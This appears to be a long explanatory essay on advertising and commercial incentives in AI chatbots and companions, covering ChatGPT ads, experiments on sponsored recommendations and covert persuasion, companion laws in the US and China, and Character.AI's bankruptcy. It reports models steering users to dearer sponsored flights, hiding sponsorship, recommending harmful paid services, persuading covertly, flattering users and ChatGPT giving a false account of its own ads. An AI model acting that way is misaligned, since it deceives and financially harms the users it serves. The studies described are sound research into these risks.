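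ChatGPT is not a reliable source on its own ads. In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, a reporter asked ChatGPT why she wasn't seeing any. It replied that ads appeared only on mobile devices and made a chart to explain this. OpenAI told AdExchanger that the explanation was entirely untrue.

In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected "consumer trust metrics", but it did not define these metrics or give any figures. Even stable trust would be weak evidence that the ads did not influence answers, because people who don't notice an influence have no reason to trust the assistant less.

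### What it would take to check the answers

In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) define commercial influence as the difference between what a system does and what it would have done without the commercial intervention. If an assistant recommends a certain hotel in 40% of conversations about Paris, but would have recommended it in 30% if nobody had paid, the influence is ten percentage points. A user sees only one recommendation, and a researcher who repeats the question a thousand times can estimate the 40% but not the 30%.

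Because OpenAI lets Free users turn ads off, researchers could test whether showing ads changes the assistant's recommendations. They could open many new Free accounts, turn ads off in half of them at random, and ask every account the same questions about hotels and phones. If the accounts with ads recommended advertisers' products more often, the answers would not be independent of advertising. If there was no difference, ads would probably not be influencing answers in individual conversations. But OpenAI might still have trained the model in a way that favoured advertisers, which the experiment would not detect because it would affect both groups equally.

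Some kinds of influence would be hard to find even with such a comparison. Qiu and Mei distinguish between mentioning a product, describing a product category favourably, directing people towards an action and shaping their preferences over time. An assistant that gradually encouraged its users to think of shopping as a cure for boredom would create more occasions for ads without naming a brand. According to Qiu and Mei, the major companies' published policies as of May 2026 all either kept ads separate from answers or excluded them, and none disclosed an auction for places inside the text of answers.

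### When the instructions favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants for a travel company. The instructions encouraged, but did not require, each model to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to recommend either a sponsored one or a similar one at roughly half the price.

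Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). This is less harmful than the reverse, but the well-off users had not asked for a flight that cost twice as much.

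The booking task was one of seven situations in which Wu and colleagues expected the interests of the user and the company to conflict. They derived the situations from American advertising law and from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, such as being relevant and giving as much information as the listener needs. The table mostly shows examples with higher rates.

| Situation | What the model did for the company | Example |
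|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, with the sponsored one dearer | Recommended the dearer one | Grok 4.1 Fast, 83% |
| The user asks to buy from a company that is not a sponsor | Brought up a sponsored alternative | GPT-5.1, 88% |
| The model describes both products | Described the sponsored one more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast, 96% |
| The model brings up a sponsored product | Did not say that it was sponsored | Claude 4.5 Opus, 98% |
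| The sponsored product has a drawback, here its price | Left out the price | Qwen 3 Next, 24% |
| The model can solve a problem itself | Recommended a paid service anyway | Gemini 3 Pro, 31% |
| The sponsored service is likely to harm the user | Recommended it | GPT-5.1, 71% |

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a check for factual errors would have missed the favouritism. Claude almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A model can therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

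The researchers also tried to measure how much each model took account of the user's money and the company's. They varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20% of the price. They then fitted a formula for the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other recommendation:

log-odds = α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ

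Here *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*ₙ the price of the other, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The value of β shows how strongly the model responds to the user's loss, γ how strongly it responds to the company's gain, and α how far it favours the sponsor regardless of either. If the flights cost $1,300 and $600, the extra $700 is 35% of the user's wealth if they have $2,000, but 0.35% if they have $200,000.

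Most models responded to the user's loss, but less consistently to the commission. This suggests they were following an instruction to favour sponsors more than pursuing the company's profit. A company could still get much of what it wanted with one sentence of instructions. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average.

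Telling models to act only in the customer's interest did not reliably stop them from recommending the sponsored flight. In tests by Wu and colleagues, many models given this instruction recommended it less often, but few stopped entirely. GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. A provider that instructs its model to put users first would therefore have to test whether the model complies.

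### Asking for a table

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten models with published parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models averaged 53%. The basic finding therefore holds for models that Wu and colleagues had not tried.

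They also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's. The models were already able to compare the flights fairly, and a table makes it hard to overlook that one flight costs twice as much.

The request is less helpful to someone who does not know what to compare. In another test, a user in financial distress asked for help while the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The OpenAI models mentioned such lenders or loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted mentions by searching for names and phrases, so a warning against a lender would also count. They found little sign of this problem in the 30 replies they read. They think only better safety training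 would help such a user.

The replication also shows how sensitive these percentages are to the way replies are scored. In a first attempt, the program that judged the replies was also given the models' private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring". It counted this as telling users about the sponsorship, so the measured rate of concealment was only 3%. After the researchers corrected the error, the rate averaged about 70%.

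One of the replication's claims to match the original study is doubtful. It reports an α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5, close to the original 0.86, and treats both as log-odds. But the original values are probably probabilities, since they all lie between 0 and 1, including 0.00 for a version of Claude that seems never to have favoured the sponsor. The plain percentages are better evidence that the result replicates.

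### Choosing an eBook

All the users in these tests were fictional, so they could not reject the advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, report two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 regular eBook readers each chose a real book to receive. The researchers had secretly made a fifth of the catalogue sponsored, at random, and promoted those books in one of five ways:

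- A search engine put sponsored books near the top of its results.
- A chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally.
- A chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- A chatbot did the same, but the researchers had warned people about it and labelled the books "Sponsored".
- A chatbot tried to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of named books that were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias scored zero.

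| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Putting these books first in a chat made little difference to how often people chose them compared with search, but persuasion more than doubled the rate. Only 22% of the people in the ordinary persuasion group noticed any bias. Those who did could usually name the promoted books, so the main difficulty was suspecting the chatbot at all.

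Hiding the persuasion made it harder to notice but also less effective. A company that wants to avoid complaints might still prefer the hidden version, because sponsored books got almost twice the share they got in search.

The disclosure result is the most troubling for regulators. The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a reduction of about 12 points, but even that would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. In the earlier studies of drug prices, merely thinking about persuasion had cancelled the benefit of a company's caring language, but here an explicit warning did not stop the chatbot from persuading people.

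Salvi and colleagues told five models to persuade people, and all five did so about equally well. Wu and colleagues had found large differences between models, but they had only encouraged the models to favour sponsors. A model's resistance to mild encouragement may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would respond to a firm instruction.

### Whether people regretted the book

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had made people want the books, reasoning that people who had merely given in would have taken the money.

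That is a reasonable interpretation, but the result does not show that persuasion is harmless. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as good as the others. Real sponsors may pay to promote products that cost more, like the flights, or that people would not otherwise buy. Most people in every group also preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so few can have cared much which book they got.

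The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, a drop of roughly one in seven. It fell by 3.2 points for the chatbot that only put sponsored books first and hardly at all for the search engine. People seem to mind promotion more when it comes from a chatbot than from a search engine. However, the fall was just as large among people who had known about the promotion from the start.

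### How far the experiments apply to ChatGPT

In the experiments with the strongest results, the company told the advice-giving model to favour a sponsor. OpenAI says it keeps advertisers away from the model that answers ChatGPT users. According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, the orchestrator runs separately from the system that generates answers. If so, neither the 61% figure nor GPT-5.1's record with flights describes what ChatGPT does to its users.

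The chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first is closer to OpenAI's design, and it did not sell significantly more of them than the search engine did. But it included those books in its own recommendations without labeling them, while ChatGPT's ads are labeled and appear outside the answer. No published experiment has measured how ads like ChatGPT's affect what people buy or how much they trust the answer above them.

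The experiments show that a provider could drop the separation between ads and answers with a few lines of instructions, and that most users would not notice. The answers might not get much worse either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early test of a chatbot that wove personalised ads into its replies, found that the ads lowered performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep its promise, since people might stop asking for advice if they discovered that recommendations were paid for. But it earns money when people see or click on ads, so it also has a reason to make ads more prominent and to want more conversations where ads can appear. It may also loosen its rules on sensitive topics, since it has said it will "expand responsibly" as its safeguards improve.

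### When the adviser is also a friend

Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetization, said that in his experience ads had never entered "as intimate an environment as ChatGPT", according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He presented this as a reason to put users' trust first. But a former OpenAI researcher who resigned after the company announced the ads warned in the New York Times that such personal conversations create a potential for manipulation that nobody yet has the tools to understand.

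A rule against ads on sensitive topics is hard to apply to a friendship, because friends talk about all kinds of things. AdExchanger reports that OpenAI trains its filters to distinguish people discussing their own mental health from people learning about mental illness, and only the second group may see ads. If a woman whose father has died talks to ChatGPT about her grief on Monday, the filters should keep ads out of that conversation. But if she asks on Tuesday what to cook for the funeral guests, that looks like a request for recipes, and OpenAI gives grocery delivery as an example of a suitable ad for such requests. She might welcome the ad or feel that someone was using her father's funeral to sell to her.

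A labelled ad for groceries doesn't change the assistant's advice. A paid recommendation would wrong the user more seriously, because she would take it as the opinion of a friend with nothing to gain. People ask for a neutral comparison table when they suspect a salesman, but few would ask a friend for one, so the defence that worked so well for flights would probably not occur to her.

Nobody has shown that people who feel close to an assistant are easier to persuade. The eBook readers had never used their chatbot before and had no reason to feel anything for it. Closeness could make people less critical of an assistant's suggestions. It could also make them quicker to notice when a companion that usually asks about their sister starts praising a brand of coffee, and angrier when they learn that the praise is advertising.

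To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to spend four weeks talking to the same assistant either about their lives or only about practical tasks. Everyone would then choose a product with its help, and for half of each group the assistant would promote sponsored products. These should be slightly worse value than the others, so that people who follow the advice end up worse off. Researchers would measure what people chose and whether they noticed the promotion, then reveal the sponsorship and see whether people still confided in the assistant a week later. Further groups could see a separate, labelled ad like those in ChatGPT.

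Such an experiment would be expensive. With the eBooks, persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. If it had the same effect on people who had discussed only tasks with the assistant, and raised sponsored choices by 44 points among those who felt close to it, researchers would need roughly 650 people in each of the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could run a version for much less money, since it already knows which users talk to ChatGPT about their lives and which click on the ads.

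## Whether the caring role can be protected from the commercial one

OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. If it does, advertisers cannot buy recommendations, but OpenAI can still gain when people talk more, pay more or confide more. A provider can address these other incentives by telling users about them, changing how it earns money or adopting rules for its own models. Lawmakers can also force it to act.

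### Reminders

A New York law that began as Senate Bill S3008C requires providers of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though it need not appear there more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. A user who reads it almost certainly knew this already, and she learns nothing about the company or what it gains if she keeps talking.

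Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may even be harmful. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders could make already isolated people more distressed (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). WUWM (2026) reports a second worry, that people who remember they are talking to a machine may confide more in it, although those conversations lack the legal protection given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

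Earp and colleagues' dilemma of salience rests on the opposite expectation, that users confide too much when they forget what they are dealing with. Both expectations could be right, but for different people. A man who is ashamed of his drinking may prefer to tell a machine because it won't think less of him, while someone who believes her companion is loyal may stop confiding once she remembers that it is a product. The effect could also depend on how a reminder is worded. The man might be reassured by "This is not a human" but probably not by "a company stores this conversation."

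Laestadius and Campos-Castillo present arguments but no trial. They accept that reminders can be useful if well worded and well timed, and Michigan State University (2026) says they want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence. New York and California adopted their reminders in 2025, before anyone had established that effect, so the case for them rested on a plausible guess.

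The three-hour interval is also an odd choice, because it misses people who talk to an AI every day but never for very long. Naveen, who talks to his AI girlfriend every morning and evening, might never get a reminder, however much he depends on her.

A notice about money would be more relevant to the conflict of interest. It could say that the company earns more when the user renews, or that the company tests which replies keep people talking. But knowing about a commercial motive may not protect people much. In the eBook experiment, a warning and labels had little measurable effect on how many people chose a sponsored book. The company would also write the notice, so it could test several versions and keep the one that shortened conversations least. The information would probably help more before a user signs up, when she can still choose another app without losing a companion.

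### Ways of paying

A subscription removes the advertiser from the relationship but still rewards the company for keeping subscribers. Suppose an app charges $10 a month and a tenth of its subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and pays $100. If the company halves the cancellation rate, the average subscriber stays for twenty months and pays $200.

If an AI companion helps a lonely man make friends at a climbing club, he may no longer want to pay for company in the evenings. The provider's accounts would record his cancellation the same way as one from a customer who left in disgust. A therapist also loses a patient who recovers, but she can see that he has recovered, and her profession expects her to let him go. Selling a fixed three-month course instead of a renewing subscription would weaken the provider's incentive to keep him, though the provider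 could still profit by persuading him to buy another.

Subscriptions also protect only the people who buy them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, cites a finding by Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, that fewer than 5% of companion chatbot users subscribe. Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users and charged $9.99 a month for its premium tier. If 5% of them had paid, the company would have earned about $10 million a month, or 50 cents per user, while serving the other 95% for free. Rijo concludes that the business model itself creates pressure to advertise. Firms such as Kontext, which raised $10 million in 2025, already sell advertising inside chatbot conversations.

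Anthropic has promised to keep advertising out of Claude. *Claude is a space to think* says that the company wants Claude to act unambiguously in users' interests, and that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations. Anthropic does not object to advertising elsewhere and has run its own campaigns. Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* reports that the pledge also rules out advertisers' influence on answers and product placements that users did not ask for. Anthropic analysed conversations with Claude and found that a significant share concerned sensitive or deeply personal topics.

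Anyone with an account can check for sponsored links. Paid influence on answers would be much harder to detect, for the reasons Qiu and Mei give. The pledge also leaves Anthropic with the same interest in renewals as any subscription company, and nothing obvious stops it from dropping the pledge. Altman called ads a last resort in 2024, and ChatGPT began showing them less than two years later. Still, a public promise has some value because users and journalists would notice if Anthropic broke it openly.

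A charity or public health service could run a companion without owners who profit from it. That would remove shareholders' interest in engagement, but a charity might still chase it, since it may need high usage figures to win its next grant. Either provider might ration replies to stay within its budget, as DeepSeek did, and either could change a companion overnight, as a company can. If the state ran the service, it could also use what people confided for its own purposes.

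The evidence for non-profit provision is mostly indirect. Flourish, a well-being app, did not manipulate users when they said goodbye, which shows that a companion can let people leave. A fair test of whether ownership matters would give a company and a charity the same model and budget, and compare how their companions treated users a year later.

### What developers promise

Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend improves their lives, not because they feel compelled. Under the constitution, Claude may give emotional support, but it should care whether the person has other support and should not encourage reliance that the person would reject on reflection. The constitution also says that Claude should not value Anthropic's commercial success for its own sake.

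OpenAI's Model Spec reaches similar conclusions but mentions friendship less. It tells models to support a user's ties to other people, even if the user thinks of the assistant as a companion, and not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. Neither document forbids people to befriend the assistant, but both try to stop the friendship from crowding out the rest of the user's life, which is close to what Lange's duty of loyalty would require.

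These rules govern the model's aims, but the company has the conflict of interest. A model with no aim of benefiting OpenAI can still serve its revenue if staff choose between versions based on usage figures. When OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the Model Spec already included a rule against flattering people. The rule did not prevent the release, but it gave everyone a standard for judging the update a mistake.

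Anthropic's constitution lets other businesses that build products on Claude give it a persona and restrict what it does, but not turn it against users' basic interests. The flight-booking experiment gives some indication of how well such a principle might work in practice. Claude 4.5 Opus, which Anthropic released shortly before it published the 2026 constitution, favoured the sponsor less often than most models, but it almost never told users about the sponsorship.

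Companion companies are in a harder position because they sell the relationship itself. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive, Colin Adams, said that a "safe and engaging user experience" remained a top priority, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). "Engaging" may only mean enjoyable here, but unlike Anthropic's constitution, his statement doesn't specify which kind of engagement is acceptable.

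A company's promises can also be broader than its detailed terms. Chinese media reported that Maoxiang, a companion app run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, already had its own review and anti-addiction system. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) compared that report with Maoxiang's privacy policy and found a narrower system. The policy said that the platform "may" require proof of age, and mostly left it to users or their guardians to turn on the mode for minors, so a child could avoid the restrictions by leaving it off. When Beijing Daily tried that mode, only four characters remained, three tutors and a homework helper.

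Outsiders can check much of what developers promise about behaviour. For example, they can say goodbye to an AI companion, tell it they have stopped seeing their friends, or ask whether they should renew their subscription. But they cannot see how the model was trained, and the company may replace it next month.

### Companion laws in California and New York

The law can at least bind a company that would prefer to break its promise. California and New York adopted laws on AI companions in 2025, and China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They differ most in how they address commercial motive.

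| Subject | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users that the companion is AI | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, with reminders every three hours | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | Always, and again if a user seems overdependent |
| Designing for dependence | No rule | No rule | Forbidden |
| Obstructing a user who wants to leave | No rule | No rule | Forbidden |
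| Giving conversations to third parties | No rule in the companion law | No rule in the companion law | Needs express consent, with legal exceptions |
| Main penalties | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 a day, at the attorney general's request | Fines up to about $30,000, or an order to stop the service |

An earlier version of a California bill required providers to take reasonable steps to stop AI companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Slot machines reward gamblers this way, and a companion could do it by occasionally sending an unexpected selfie. The same clause covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The clause was still in the bill when it reached the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Trade groups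 including TechNet opposed the bill. In a later digest reproduced by CalMatters, a duty to notify users replaces the clause.

The dropped clause was probably too broad. A companion encourages a response when it asks how a job interview went, or when it asks a suicidal user to keep talking until help arrives. But instead of removing the whole clause, the legislature could have kept the ban on unpredictable rewards, or forbidden companions to try to keep users talking after they say goodbye.

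As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) mainly concerns suicide, minors and users mistaking an AI for a human. Unlike New York's law, it lets injured users sue, but not merely because an AI companion made them feel guilty for leaving. From July 2027, providers must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they handle suicidal thoughts. The law limits the reports to this information, so they will not show the public whether companies train their companions for engagement.

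New York's law has the same gap. It applies to systems that remember users between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters and, as Rijo describes it, only to those that do all three. A provider might therefore escape the law by dropping the unprompted questions, which would at least remove one way to draw users back into conversation. The fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

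Laws in Oregon and Washington include some of what California dropped, but only for minors. Just Security reports that these laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, address reward loops and messages in which a companion acts as if the user were abandoning it. These provisions wouldn't have helped the woman whose Replika made her doubt her decision to leave, because she was an adult.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

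China's rules apply to services that simulate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace users' social lives, control their minds or get them addicted. They also may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm them, a ban that might cover a companion that acts cold until its user pays.

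The ban on certain objectives is the closest of these laws to Lange's view that a provider can do wrong by deciding for the wrong reasons. It is hard to enforce, because a company will rarely write down that it aims to make people dependent. Providers must submit safety assessments to regulators, including figures on how long people use the service. But Just Security notes that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, so regulators may have to infer dependence from those figures.

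The rule about leaving is easier to enforce. When a user asks to exit, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct her by continuing the interaction. Many of the replies to users' goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' audit would probably break this rule, and an inspector could repeat the audit in an afternoon. Users can copy or delete their chat records, and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information, with some legal exceptions.

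China's fines are small. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they reach about $15,000 in serious cases and $30,000 if the violation harmed someone's life or health, unless another law sets a different penalty. New York can seek up to $15,000 for a single day. Chinese state media cited estimates that the country's companion market was worth about $7.4 billion in 2025, so such a fine would matter little to a large provider, while an order to close the service would matter a lot.

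Large providers acted before any such order. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two biggest AI apps, shut down user-created characters on the day the rules took effect, ten days after announcing it. Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. ByteDance, which owns both Doubao and Maoxiang, directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang. The closure therefore ended many relationships, but ByteDance kept a commercial interest in such relationships, and smaller apps kept running.

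This is evidence that the law can change what large companies sell, but not yet that users are better off. The rules require advance notice of a service's closure if possible, and ten days may be enough. A loyal provider would probably have given people longer to say goodbye. The rules also protect users from commercial pressure but add political pressure, because companions may not produce content that runs counter to "core socialist values". A companion therefore might not be free to agree with a user who complains about the government.

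### The US inquiry into engagement

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they earn money from engagement. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission also asked how they develop characters, test for harm and use what people tell their chatbots. Its main concern was children and teenagers.

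The FTC can compel companies to hand over information that outside researchers can't access. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says its orders ask for detailed data on product features, engagement and internal governance. With the right documents, the commission could learn whether a company knew that its companion made it hard for users to leave and kept it that way because engagement improved.

But the orders rest on a power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. DLA Piper warns that such studies often take years to produce a public report. Just Security found that after nearly a year, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action. The inquiry may eventually supply the best evidence about commercial motive, but so far it has not protected users.

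### When the provider goes bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and plans to sell all or most of its assets. Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Earlier in the year, the company and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits by families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using Character.AI. Kentucky had also sued over harm to children, and Pennsylvania over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Lawsuits can evidently cost a companion company a great deal. But these concerned alleged harm and deception, and a company could avoid such lawsuits while still training its chatbots for engagement.

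The commercial side of the relationship is especially clear in bankruptcy. The board chose a court-supervised sale to "maximize value for all stakeholders", and part of that value may come from what users told their characters. The company's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts, voice recordings and images in connection with a sale. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026) reports that forty attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. They noted that the company collects emotional and health-related disclosures and uses its data partly to make money.

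On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an independent ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) says that on 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, and that what would happen to the conversations was still undecided on 2 November. On 4 November the court approved the bidding rules, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

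Character.AI kept running in the meantime, and the company said it intended to warn subscribers before changing paid features. It expected to find a buyer by late November or early December. A buyer could keep the characters and raise the price, or take the technology and close the service. Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property.

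The company reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts. Deleting an account may be the surest way to keep old conversations out of a sale, but it would also erase the history a user shares with a character they think of as a friend.
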